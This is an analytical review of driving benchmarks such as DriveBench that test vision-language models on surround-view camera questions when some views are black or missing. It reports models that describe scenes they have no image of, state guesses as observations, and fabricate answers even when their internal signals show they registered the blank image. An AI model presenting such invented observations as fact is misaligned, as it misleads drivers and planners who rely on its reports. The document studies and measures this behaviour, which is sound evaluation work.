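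A fluent answer to an "objects" question can earn 30 points for its language alone. The multiple-choice rubric gives some credit for mentioning a sensor problem, but a model that abstains loses the 50 points for the correct option. None of the rubrics has a separate penalty for describing something the model was not shown. Such a penalty would be hard to apply because the judge receives only text. That text includes the reference answer and sometimes the question and a description of the object, but no note that the image was black.

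In one published example, Qwen2-VL 72B was asked about a grey car in the back view and answered "going ahead" both with the image and without it. With the image, it explained that the car was in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle, which is wrong for a car seen by the rear camera. Without the image, it explained that there were no visible signs of turning or stopping, which would be true of any black image. Both answers received 75 points, with identical scores on each criterion. The judge's comment on the blind answer credited the model with relying on the visual description of a grey car, but that description came from the judge's own prompt and does not appear in the answer.

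Another pair of answers concerns the back-left view, the one that failed in the lane-change example. Qwen2-VL 72B had to suggest an action in response to a motorcycle. With a clean image, it mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and advised stopping. With black images, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and advised slowing down or stopping. Both answers were wrong in much the same way, since the reference answer was to keep going at the same speed. The judge gave the clean-image answer 43 points and the black-image answer 77. Of the 40 points available for the action, they received 10 and 30 respectively.

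The Frame Lost samples compare four models on a scene with several trucks. Xie and colleagues observe that GPT-4o named objects that were visible in the remaining images, while LLaVA-NeXT and DriveLM-Agent described some that were not. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL received 60 points each, LLaVA-NeXT 58 and DriveLM-Agent 40. GPT-4o's two-point lead over LLaVA-NeXT comes entirely from grammar. An example about water splashes has a different scene and different answers but the same four totals, with identical points for each criterion. Either the judge barely distinguishes between answers to this type of question or someone reused the scores when preparing the figure.

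The judge scores more strictly when it has more context. Xie and colleagues had it score one planning answer three times. The answer recommended slowing down or stopping for a truck, while the correct action in the reference was again to keep going at the same speed. Given only the rubric, the reference and the answer, the judge awarded 86 points. The score dropped to 65 when they added the question and to 60 when they also added a description of the object. Even with all this context, the judge gave the answer half of the points for its action.

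The judge score also has problems on multiple-choice questions, where a correct answer is easy to check. InternVL2's accuracy on these questions falls from 56.5% with clean images to 23.5% with black ones, but its judge score rises from 46.6 to 52.5. A correct option is worth 50 points, so correct options contribute 28 points to the first average and 12 to the second. The points for everything else must therefore have risen from 18 to 41 out of a possible 50. Mentioning that the image was black could have earned InternVL2 up to 15 points for awareness of sensor limitations, which isn't enough to explain the rise. Humans average only 47.7 with clean images, below InternVL2's score with black ones, because they chose an option without writing an explanation.

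LLaVA-NeXT has the reverse problem. With all images black, it chooses the correct option 34.5% of the time, which should guarantee an average of at least 17 points, but its reported average is 4.2. Either the judge often failed to apply its rubric, or the program that calculated accuracy found correct options in replies where the judge did not.

Older automatic measures don't solve this. ROUGE-L scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. On planning questions, GPT-4o gets 6.5 with clean images and 6.4 with black ones, while DriveLM-Agent gets 53.1 and 46.8. Xie and colleagues attribute DriveLM-Agent's high scores mainly to the answer format it learned in fine-tuning. (The supplement's ROUGE-L results for prediction are unreliable for this model, as they repeat its multiple-choice accuracies number for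 number.)

### Scoring abstentions and fabrications separately

A better score would take into account whether the model had the evidence it needed. For DriveBench's questions about a single marked object, this requires no new annotation, since the testers know which images they turned black. One simple version would award points as follows:

| Answer | Object visible | Image black |
| --- | --- | --- |
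| Correct option | +1 | −1 |
| Abstention | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong option | −1 | −1 |

A definite answer about a black image loses a point even if it is correct, because it is still fabricated. The person or planner who receives a lucky guess will rely on the next guess in the same way, even though the lucky one did no damage. An answer should count as an abstention if it includes both a statement that the image is black and the observation that most vehicles go straight ahead, because the reader can then see what the answer is based on.

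Suppose half of the images in a test are black, and "going ahead" is the correct answer for half of the black images and half of the visible ones. The careful model from the earlier example gets 60% right on the visible images and abstains on the black ones.

| Model | Exact-match accuracy | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful model | 30% | 0.60 |
| Always answers "going ahead" | 50% | −0.50 |
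| Always abstains | 0% | 0.50 |

The careful model now comes first and the constant guesser last. The model that always abstains still scores close to the top, because the careful model is wrong 40% of the time even when objects are visible. The careful model's lead would grow with its accuracy on visible objects. The weights depend on the tester's priorities. A tester who cares most about blind spots might subtract far more for a wrong "the lane is clear" than for an unnecessary warning. Any such score should therefore come with the counts of correct, abstaining and fabricated answers, separately for visible and black images.

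Questions about the whole scene need a further step, because a surviving view may contain the answer. Testers could use the 3D boxes in nuScenes to list the vehicles and people visible in the remaining images, then give the judge this list and the names of the dark cameras. The judge would check each object in the answer against the list instead of giving one overall score. A person would still need to check signs, traffic lights and hydrants, since the nuScenes boxes don't cover them. Testers should count general advice such as "keep a safe distance" separately, because it fits almost any street and earns points whether or not the cameras work.

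## Whether models notice that a view is missing

Suppose again that the back-left camera is dead and someone asks whether the ego vehicle can move into the left lane. A model could show in several ways that it has noticed:

- It volunteers the fault, mentioning the black image although nobody asked about it.
- It reports the fault when someone asks whether all the cameras are working.
- It adjusts its answer, for example by declining to call the lane clear.

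A model can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might correctly report that the back-left image is black, then describe an empty stretch of road when asked about the lane. Adjusting matters most for safety, and reporting on request matters least because simple software outside the model can detect a black image.

DriveBench's standard questions don't mention the damage to the images, so they test whether a model reports it unprompted. The system prompt discourages this somewhat, because it instructs the model to give its selected option along with an explanation. A model can mention a black image in the explanation, but it is still instructed to choose an option. Xie and colleagues conclude that VLMs have a limited capacity to identify damage without prompting, and that their answers often feign an understanding of the scene. They don't report how many answers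 mentioned a black image.

The accuracies set a minimum for how often models failed to decline. GPT-4o scored 59.5% with every image black, so in at least 59.5% of its replies it gave an answer about an object it had no image of. Adding earlier frames, also black, made little difference in a small follow-up test. Xie and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 7B the two previous keyframes as well, and it still chose the correct option 51.5% of the time.

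### When the question mentions the failure

In the first of two experiments on awareness, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the questions so that they mentioned the damage, and change the reference answers where necessary. The table shows the change in each model's accuracy from its earlier score, in percentage points, on the questions about marked road users.

| Model | Camera Crash: change | Camera Crash: accuracy with mention | Frame Lost: change | Frame Lost: accuracy with mention |
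| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | −12.94 | 37.1% | −10.99 | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −20.94 | 37.1% | −29.85 | 26.2% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | +7.19 | 46.2% | +11.01 | 40.5% |
| Phi-3 | +3.03 | 35.5% | +8.29 | 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | −16.37 | 42.1% | −9.31 | 47.7% |
| InternVL2 | −17.51 | 33.0% | −0.23 | 30.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | −6.13 | 24.9% | −18.29 | 8.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −2.79 | 47.2% | −8.97 | 41.0% |
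| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −1.27 | 48.7% | −0.26 | 49.7% |

(These accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 197 for Camera Crash and 195 for Frame Lost. A few of the 200 questions seem to have dropped out in the rewriting, so changes of a point or so mean nothing.)

The two Qwen2-VL models' scores moved in opposite directions in large part because they started at different levels. The 7B model hardly used the images in the standard test, so many of its correct answers there were lucky guesses. If the mention made it decline more often, it lost those guesses. The 72B model had already fallen to 39.0% and 29.5%, so it had fewer lucky guesses to lose and more room to gain. A black image does not show which way a car is moving, so most of the 72B model's 11-point gain under Frame Lost probably came from guessing "going ahead" more often. If both explanations are right, the 7B model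 behaved more honestly than the 72B model, even though its score fell.

A low starting point can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-NeXT also started low under Frame Lost, at 26.5%, and fell to 8.2%. At 8.2%, the model probably often picked no option, either out of caution or because its replies were garbled.

Declining to answer almost certainly still counted as an error. LLaVA-1.5 13B, which always answered "going ahead" in the standard test, kept a score close to 50%. If GPT-4 had changed many of the reference answers to "cannot be determined", the score of a model that always gives the same answer would have dropped by more than a point.

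Some of the lost accuracy was a reaction to the mention of damage itself. Across the 13 other kinds of damage, which include mild ones such as excess brightness, naming the damage lowered accuracy by an average of 7.4 points for GPT-4o, 8.0 for Qwen2-VL 7B and 8.4 for Qwen2-VL 72B. GPT-4o's losses for missing views are only about four to six points larger than its average. For Qwen2-VL 7B the difference is 13 points under Camera Crash and 22 under Frame Lost, so this model did react to missing images in particular. Naming the damage raised Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy only under Camera Crash and Frame Lost.

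Xie and colleagues take the drop in accuracy as a sign that some models have a degree of awareness, which they express only when prompted. But the experiment can't show whether a model noticed the fault or just followed the wording of the question. In one reply quoted in the preprint, the model declines to answer "given the camera crash corruption", which is the benchmark's own name for the fault. A model could have written that by relying on the question alone, without registering that the image was black. The experiment lacks a control in which the question mentions a camera failure but the image is intact. A model that checks its images would answer that question normally, so a refusal would suggest that it was following the wording.

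### When the question asks about the failure

In the second experiment, Xie and colleagues asked the models directly what kind of damage the images had. For Camera Crash and Frame Lost, they also asked how many cameras had failed. They report one score per model for sensor failures as a group, ranging from 9.00% for DriveLM-Agent to 52.25% for Qwen2-VL 72B. The group includes colour saturation, which leaves every view in place.

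If the three faults count equally, as the decimals in the scores suggest, a model that always recognised saturation and never recognised a missing image would score 33.3%. Nine of the twelve models score less than that. The published score therefore allows a wide range of results for missing views alone:

| Model | Sensor-failure score | Possible score on Camera Crash and Frame Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
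| Qwen2-VL 72B | 52.25% | 28% to 78% |
| Oryx | 50.50% | 26% to 76% |
| GPT-4o | 44.25% | 16% to 66% |
| InternVL2 | 29.92% | 0% to 45% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.83% | 0% to 34% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 9.00% | 0% to 14% |

Even these ranges cover both naming the fault and counting the failed cameras, and a model could recognise a black image but miscount. The question "what is the current corruption" also implies that something is wrong. The test would need to include clean images to measure how often a model reports a dead camera when all six work.

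Xie and colleagues use this experiment to argue that LLaVA-1.5 can detect damage but ignores it. The argument holds for motion blur, which the 13B version identified 79.75% of the time. It scored only 24.08% on sensor failures, so it may well not recognise a missing view.

The two experiments suggest that reporting a fault and adjusting to it are separate skills, although accuracy is a crude measure of adjustment. Qwen2-VL 72B was the best at identifying sensor failures, yet it became more accurate when the question mentioned one, which suggests it was guessing more. Qwen2-VL 7B was much worse at identifying failures but changed its answers the most.

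### Naming the camera that supports an answer

To adjust sensibly to a missing view, a model has to identify which camera a question depends on. If it uses the front view for evidence about the left lane, it has no reason to change its answer when the back-left view is missing. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo tested whether models could identify the right camera by having them name the supporting camera, or "none", for each of their 122 questions.

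The evaluation had three settings. In view selection, the model received all six images and named only the camera. In the oracle setting, it received only the correct image and answered the question. In the joint setting, it received all six images and had to get both the camera and the answer right. The table gives percentages, and the last two columns are for multiple-choice answers.

| Model | Correct camera | Oracle | Joint |
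| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 82.6 | 89.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemini | 74.1 | 89.3 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.6 | 66.4 | 43.5 |
| InternVL3 | 61.5 | 82.0 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.6 | 78.7 | 8.4 |

Wang and colleagues see the drop from oracle to joint scores as evidence that finding the right view is a major bottleneck. But part of the drop occurs because the joint score requires two correct responses and the oracle score only one. By their counts, Claude got both the camera and the answer right in the separate runs for 97 of the 122 questions, or 79.5%. By this estimate, about 10 of the 16 points it loses come from the stricter requirement, and the other six from having to do both tasks at once with six images. For GPT-5.4, about 14 points come from the stricter requirement and six from doing both tasks at once.

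The same counts include 192 cases, out of 732 across all models, in which the model named the wrong camera but answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accounts for 86 of these cases. Wang and colleagues interpret them as shortcuts or misattributed evidence. But the answers come from the oracle run, where the model was given the correct image, and the camera choices come from a different run, so the correct answers weren't necessarily guesses.

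Wang and colleagues also describe a bias towards the front camera, which models may choose even when the key evidence is in a side or rear view. They don't report how often this happens, but their results by region are consistent with it. Claude named the correct camera for 97% of the questions that depend on the front and 46% of those that depend on the side. The figures are 89% and 54% for GPT-5.4, and 88% and 58% for Gemini. Wang and colleagues also observed confusion between neighbouring cameras, which would lower the side scores too.

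This bias raises scores on the dataset. The percentages imply 88 front questions, 26 side questions and only two rear ones. If "front" means the single front camera, a model that named it every time would score 72%, well above Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3 and just below Gemini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by contrast, got none of the front questions right but 46% of the side ones, so it may have been mixing up the camera names or the order of the images.

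The questions most relevant to a lost camera are the five that no view can answer, though the published percentages imply there were six. The prompt offered "none" as an option, but Claude and Qwen2.5-VL-7B each chose it for only one of these questions, and the other four models never did. Assuming six questions, that is two correct abstentions in 36 attempts. Five or six questions are too few to rank the models, but all six models failed on most of them.

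Every camera was working in this test. To choose "none", a model had to detect that six ordinary street images lacked the evidence it needed, which is arguably harder than detecting a black image. The result suggests that these models tend to pick a plausible view when the right one isn't there, but it does not predict how often they would miss a dead camera.

### Abstention tests outside driving

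Most tests of newer models on blank or absent images use a single picture and don't involve driving. *MIRAGE* (2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that the user never supplied. It reports that models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average, with no added instructions, so a user whose upload fails can get a description instead of an error message. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57.3% to 75.0% in 14 VLMs, in a test that included unrelated pictures as well as blank and noise images.

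How often models abstain depends heavily on the prompt. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) made about half of a set of exam and document questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of an image or rewriting the question. With a standard prompt that left them free to abstain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of the unanswerable exam questions and GPT-5 on 4.9%. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to 41.7% and 37.2%, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by one point for Claude and six and a half points for GPT-5.

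Madhusudhan and colleagues also tested a second agent that could replace an answer with "I don't know". Claude then abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 60.7% to 38.2%. A driving model that abstained this readily would often do so even with all its cameras working. The models also abstained more often when evidence was absent than when it was degraded or contradictory, in which case they attempted to interpret it. A mud-covered lens may therefore be more likely than a dead camera to lead to a fabricated answer.

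Unlike in all these cases, losing one camera leaves five good images, and the model can build an answer from them whether or not they are relevant. *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tests a closer case, in which every video frame is zeroed but the sound still plays. Gemini-2.0-Flash correctly chose the "none of the above" option only 3.04% of the time. In more than 95% of trials it answered from the sound instead.

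Fabricated answers are also harder to recognise when some images remain. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that a model's output alone does not show whether it used the image it was given, so the paper compares each answer with the one the model gives without the image. Refusals need checking too, because a model may decline for the wrong reason. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tracks both whether a model refuses and the reason it states. The reason matters in a vehicle because unclear lane markings and a dead back-left camera call for different responses.

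None of these tests covers surround-view driving. DriveBench does, but only with older models, and Javadov and colleagues told their models which views were missing. No one appears to have published how often a current model mentions a black view without being asked when the other five views are good.

Training can reduce how often models answer from blank or wrong images, at least when the input is a single image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), it lowered the rate across ten models from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models no longer fabricate answers about blank images, though they now decline some questions about valid ones. They still sometimes answer from a wrong image if it comes from the same domain as the right one. A frozen frame is such an image, because it shows a real street from the right camera at the wrong time.

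## Where invented answers come from

When an image is black, a model still has the question, the answer options, the prompt and everything it learned in training. It can build an answer from any of these, and the answer is often correct.

### The camera name and the coordinates

DriveBench's question about the grey car in the back view identifies it only by the tag "c2, CAM_BACK, 0.5443, 0.5639". The tag alone implies that there is an object, because somebody marked it. The coordinates put it 54% of the way across the back view and 56% of the way down, almost directly behind the ego vehicle. An object there is probably a vehicle on the same road, and most vehicles on a road are going straight.

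Qwen2-VL 72B gave a similar explanation when it received only black images. It answered "going ahead", explaining that the object was in the centre of the image, appeared to be moving forward and showed no signs of turning. The position was right because it came from the tag, but the model had no image of the object to support the rest. GPT-4o's answer inferred movement from position more explicitly when bit errors had destroyed the marked car in the same image. It stated that an object slightly right of centre was probably aligned with the road and therefore moving straight along it.

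The red-box test by Xie and colleagues gives an idea of how much the tag helps. On black images, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 56.5% with the coordinates. Without them, it always answered "going ahead" and scored 50.0%, a difference of 13 questions out of 200. Only 100 of the 200 marked objects are going ahead, so with the coordinates the model must have got at least 13 turning ones right without seeing them. It may have learned that vehicles in certain parts of certain views tend to be turning, though a gain of 13 questions in a single run could be partly luck. The question reworded to omit the coordinates also seems to omit the camera's name, so the test doesn't separate the effects of the two.

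### The commonest answer

In DriveLM, the dataset behind DriveBench, about 78.6% of the answers about the ego vehicle's behaviour are "going straight". Xie and colleagues count 3,211 such answers among 4,072 in the training set, and 879 of them describe a vehicle that isn't moving. A model fine-tuned on this data can answer almost four in five of these questions correctly without learning anything from the images. This is how DriveLM-Agent could keep most of its perception accuracy with its visual features zeroed.

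Two measures from *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026), a study of questions about traffic videos, help measure this effect. The blind gap is accuracy without images minus the accuracy of random guessing, and the visual gain is accuracy with images minus accuracy without them. On DriveBench's questions about marked road users, GPT-4o has a blind gap of 26 points and a visual gain of −0.5 points. Always answering "going ahead", which is correct half the time, is enough to produce a blind gap of 17 points.

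Newer models have the same habit on some tasks. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash with the images removed. Scores on three tasks barely changed because constant answers matched the most frequent labels. Scores on tasks that depended on the images fell by up to 60 points. On the driving questions in *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), an old model, LLaVA-1.6-7B, did about equally well with and without images, while three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points without them. The prompt in that test stated that there was no image and asked for an answer from general knowledge, so the scores without images measure how well the models answer from general knowledge, not how often they fabricate.

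### Cues in the answer options

The wording of multiple-choice options can also reveal the answer. Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, describe an extreme case from the robotaxi company Zoox. They used almost 60,000 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above, each labelled with what one road user does, such as turning or changing lanes. Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer, and wrote three wrong options.

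The team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on these questions and tested it with the video zeroed. It still chose the correct option 91.9% of the time, 66.9 points above chance. People who had the video averaged 88.7% on a sample of the questions. The text cues were not obvious, since the team had checked that correct answers were spread evenly over the four positions and had read a sample for giveaways. Models without this fine-tuning gained much less from the text, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.1 points above chance without video. Testing an off-the-shelf model without images is therefore not enough to show that a dataset has no text cues.

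To remove the cues, Kulgod and colleagues stopped generating wrong options and instead took them from the correct answers to other clips with different labels, changing only the name of the road user. Every option had been written as a correct answer, so style no longer distinguished right options from wrong ones. A model trained on the new questions answered 27.9% correctly without video, 2.9 points above chance. Its accuracy with video was 75.7%, compared with 93.8% on the original questions, which suggests that text cues had contributed a good part of the original score.

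Changing the training recovered most of the loss. Early in training, many of the questions had their options removed, so the model had to write the answer itself. The training also updated the parts of the model that process images. Accuracy rose to 92.1% with video and stayed within five points of chance without it.

Some questions included the option that the road user was not visible. When this option was wrong for the real clip, the model trained on the original questions still picked the correct manoeuvre 64.7% of the time with the video zeroed. The model trained on the new questions, which lacked the text cues, did so 0.2% of the time, and it always chose "not visible" when that was the correct answer. This is almost the right response to a blank video, but "not visible" can mean either that the road user has left the picture or that there is no picture. A driver with a failed back-left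 camera could easily take "no car visible" to mean that the lane is clear.

This study tested one small model, removed the whole video, and used clips that are not camera images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to surround views. The order of the options can also be a cue. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task whose options had a fixed layout.

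### Stock advice and familiar objects

Many open questions have a safe-sounding reply, even though they offer no answer options to exploit. Xie and colleagues mention "be cautious" and "maintain a safe distance" as typical defaults and regard them as a form of hallucination. That seems too broad, because general advice makes no claim about the street. It becomes a fabrication when the model supports it with a detail from a scene it has no image of, such as a pedestrian near the kerb.

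Models also list objects that streets usually contain. In one DriveBench example with heavy water splashes on the lens, most answers included traffic lights and pedestrians, although neither was visible in the images. The reference answer for that scene does include a red light and a person on a bicycle. An invented object can therefore turn out to be real, and a comparison with the reference would credit the model for it.

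In the Frame Lost example with several trucks, the reference lists a black pickup and a black SUV behind the ego vehicle, a white truck to the front right and a yellow truck in front. GPT-4o reported trucks in the front, front-left, front-right and back-right images. It also reported buildings, road signs and a pedestrian, and gave the camera for each object. LLaVA-NeXT listed three trucks, a fire hydrant, a stop sign and a traffic light. DriveLM-Agent listed a white truck, a red light and the same white sedan twice. Xie and colleagues judged that the objects GPT-4o reported were visible and that some of those listed by the other two models were not, though they don't mark which ones.

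DriveLM-Agent's answer follows a sentence pattern from its training data, "there is a [colour] [vehicle] to the [direction] of the ego vehicle". The model probably fills the slots with common values when the image provides none, which would also explain the repeated sedan. LLaVA-NeXT placed its trucks at the centre, left and right of "the image", which doesn't identify any of the six cameras, so its answer is harder to check than GPT-4o's. The example covers one scene and one answer per model, so it illustrates the behaviour but doesn't show how often it occurs.

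### Why a black image does not stop the answer

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces invented answers to ordinary training, in which every question comes with its proper image. Training never corrects a model's response to a missing image, so the model answers as if it had filled in the image from the question. *MIRAGE* reports that the models it tested often described an image that would lead to their chosen answer, without mentioning the shortcut they had used to reach that answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from descriptions of real images.

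When a model invents an answer about a blank image, it usually seems to have registered that the image is blank. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, blanked single images for nine open models and examined the models' internal signals as well as their answers.

| What happened | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| The model declined to answer | 47.8% |
| The blank registered and affected the output, but the model fabricated an answer | 28.1% |
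| The output hardly depended on the image | 18.6% |
| The blank did not register | 5.6% |

So in more than half of the cases where a model answered, it had information about the fault but didn't act on it. Of the fabricated answers in the second row, 80% contained no hint that the image was blank. The Qwen3-VL models declined in 93% to 98% of cases, while Pixtral-12B answered in 72%.

The wording of the question can further weaken the influence of the image. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested this with cooking videos and questions that recited the recipe before asking for the last action. It compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B assigned to its next word for a real video and for a blank one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.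 The divergence was 4.27 with a neutral question and 0.48 with the recipe in the question, so the video made little difference once the question contained a likely answer.

A driving question that names an object, its camera and its position may have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have measured this on surround views.

### When the common answer is wrong

When a camera fails, a model can guess correctly most of the time and still miss the cases for which the camera is needed. Suppose the left lane is clear 95% of the time when the driver wants to move into it. With the back-left camera dead, a model that always reports a clear lane is right 19 times out of 20, but it misses every vehicle that is there, because its guess contains no information about whether the lane is occupied.

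The consequences are just as lopsided. If waiting does one unit of harm and moving into an occupied lane does *C* units, then acting on the guess does 0.05 × *C* units of harm on average. Acting on the guess is better only if *C* is below 20, and a collision is surely more than 20 times as bad as a short wait.

Cautious defaults can also be wrong. In the DriveBench example with the motorcycle in the back-left view, Qwen2-VL 72B received black images and advised slowing down or stopping, although the correct action was to keep the same speed. Stopping for no reason in moving traffic could be dangerous with a motorcycle coming up behind.

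Common answers can be useful when a view is missing. A person who can't see the lane also considers how busy the road is, and it would be odd to forbid a model from doing the same. But it is dangerous for the model to present what it expects as something the camera showed.

### Inference and fabrication

Whether an answer about a missing view is honest depends on whether it states its real basis. Here are some possible answers about the dead back-left camera:

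| Answer | Actual basis | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The back view shows a silver car one lane to the left, so the lane may be occupied." | A working camera | Stated inference |
| "I have no image of that lane, but the road has been quiet." | Earlier traffic | Stated inference, too weak to act on |
| "The left lane looks clear." | General expectation | Fabricated observation |

The wording alone doesn't show whether the answer is based on the back view, because a model could also invent the silver car. A tester can check by editing the car out of the back view and asking again. If the answer depends on seeing the car, it should change.

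Some prompts make the distinction hard to express. For a 2025 competition on driving questions with damaged images, Yu, Park and colleagues instructed their model to avoid "maybe", "likely" and "seems" (*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, 2025). They also gave it a text list of the objects around the vehicle, taken from the nuScenes annotations. Such a list gives the model a basis for answering questions about an unreadable view, but a car on the road has no human annotations. Without them, a ban on hedging pushes a model to state its guesses as facts.

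Models also judge poorly whether the remaining views are enough. Javadov and colleagues asked ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, how their answers would change if the three withheld cameras came back. In the median test, the models predicted a change for 1.8% of questions, but 28.7% of answers changed. The models had called the views insufficient for 58.6% of the answers that changed and sufficient for the rest. These figures are rough because they come from only 55 questions, and a changed answer isn't always better.

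### Counting fabrications

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often models invent answers in surround-view driving. It pairs each question about a nuScenes scene with two sets of undamaged images, one of which lacks a view, an earlier frame or other evidence needed to answer. When the evidence was missing, five open models still answered 30.4% (Gemma-4-12B) to 70.6% (LLaVA-OneVision-7B) of the questions.

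The type of gap made a large difference to how often Qwen3-VL-8B abstained. On questions that need evidence from several cameras, it answered 51.7% correctly with the full evidence and abstained on all of those when the evidence was incomplete. On questions about whether something is moving, it answered 83.2% correctly with the full evidence, but for only 1.1% of the questions did it both answer correctly and abstain when evidence was missing. The model can apparently guess the motion from a single image of a car, much as models can guess "going ahead" in DriveBench.

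These counts include every unsupported answer, even one that names a real object. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) defines a hallucination rate for damaged driving images as the share of the objects a model names that are not in the scene, averaged over all images. If a view were missing, this rate would undercount unsupported answers. Suppose a model names a truck that a working camera shows, a cyclist who is in the failed camera's view, and a pedestrian who doesn't exist. The rate is one in three, although the model had no evidence for either the cyclist or the pedestrian. Checking the objects against only the surviving images gives two in three.

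The same paper also counts how often a model fails to mention a safety-critical object. With a dead camera, this measure would penalise a model for leaving out a cyclist it could not see, but not for guessing that the cyclist was there. No published study appears to count fabricated objects for each missing view.

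## What models can infer from the remaining views

When one of six cameras fails, the other five often still capture part of its view. How much they capture depends on which camera failed and where the other road users are.

### What the neighbouring cameras still show

The cameras on either side often capture the edges of a missing view, as Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *M²-Occ*, point out, but its centre is a blind spot. On a nuScenes car, the size of that blind spot varies a good deal. (The distances below assume cameras at a single point, cars 1.8 metres wide and lanes 3.5 metres apart.)

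Without the rear camera, a car directly behind is not visible in any other view unless it is within about 1.3 metres. A car overtaking in the left lane enters the back-left view only when its front is about 6 metres behind the cameras, so at a closing speed of 10 metres per second it draws level 0.6 seconds later. Without the front camera, no other view shows a car straight ahead that is more than 2.5 metres away. A car in the left lane stays partly visible in the front-left view until its rear is about 12 metres ahead.

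Losing the back-left camera leaves a much shorter gap in the next lane, about 2.5 metres long, but the gap grows with distance. At 20 metres to the side, it is 14 metres long, enough to hide three cars on a side road.

Movement across frames can help a model infer what is in some of these gaps. A car travelling 5 metres per second faster than the ego vehicle crosses the 2.5-metre gap in half a second, so a model with earlier frames could find it in the back view at one keyframe and in the front-left view at the next. A motorcycle that enters the gap and then matches the ego vehicle's speed does not appear in later images. The model can still report where the motorcycle last appeared, but that position becomes less reliable every second.

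The remaining views also show how traffic is behaving. If the front camera has failed and the cars in the front-left and front-right views have all stopped, there is probably a queue or a red light ahead, which is a good reason to slow down. The stopped traffic doesn't establish whether a pedestrian is crossing in front of the car, because a pedestrian wholly inside the gap in coverage leaves the other five images unchanged.

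For 3D detectors, researchers have measured the effect of removing each camera separately. *M-BEV* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested PETRv2, which uses the current and previous images from all six cameras, by removing both images from one camera at a time. The table gives PETRv2's mean average precision with each camera removed and the width of the wedge that only that camera covers.

| Camera removed | Wedge with no image | Mean average precision | Loss |
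| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.398 | – |
| Back left | 35° | 0.351 | 12% |
| Front left | 40° | 0.336 | 16% |
| Front right | 40° | 0.329 | 17% |
| Front | 40° | 0.302 | 24% |
| Back | 70° | 0.218 | 45% |

The losses follow the width of the missing wedge fairly well, but removing the rear camera causes a larger loss than its 70° wedge, 19% of the full circle, would suggest. There may be more annotated objects behind the car than elsewhere. The missing input may also have impaired detection in the other views, since the average position error of the objects still detected rose from 0.75 to 1.02 metres.

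A detector like PETRv2 has the positions of its cameras built in, but a VLM usually has only their names. It therefore has to infer that the right edge of the back view and the rear edge of the back-left view show the same piece of road.

### Joining one view to the next

Models often fail to relate objects across views even when every camera works. In *Spatial Reasoning with Vision-Language Models in Ego-Centric Multi-View Scenes*, Gholami, Rezaei and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 8,600 questions about scenes from three driving datasets, such as how far an object in one view is from an object in another. They used object descriptions written by people and took the answers from the datasets' 3D annotations. They left out questions that a model could answer from one view or by treating each view separately. On the multiple-choice questions, people averaged 85.3% and GPT-4o 56.7%, while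 random guessing would average 37.5%.

One task asks where an object is from the point of view of another object. People got every sampled question right, while GPT-4o got 47.7%. Gholami and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a text list of the relevant objects with estimated 3D coordinates relative to the front camera. Its average across tasks rose to 73.2%, but its score on this task rose only to 57.3%. Much of the overall gain probably came from better distance estimates. Newer models may do better.

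*CrossView* (Shah, Sharan and colleagues, August 2026) is a more recent test with 6,000 questions about videos from two to eight cameras. Of these questions, 1,750 use nuScenes. A program picked the events, correct answers and wrong options from annotations, and GPT-5.2 phrased the questions. An InternVL3.5 model supplied the activity labels for the nuScenes objects, which may help other InternVL models.

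Scores on the nuScenes questions were low for all eleven models. GPT-5.2 got 47.8% on counting, 36.5% on spatial relations, 29.2% on putting events in order and 25.4% on other questions about time. Random guessing among four options would score 25%.

In one published example, a model placed a construction fence in front of the ego vehicle when it actually ran along the right side. The front-right and back-right cameras both faced the fence almost head-on. Shah and colleagues suggest that the model read each image in isolation and so treated "straight ahead of the camera" as "straight ahead of the car". A model that makes this mistake couldn't reliably use neighboring cameras' overlap with a failed camera's view, because it would put objects it saw there on the wrong side of the car.

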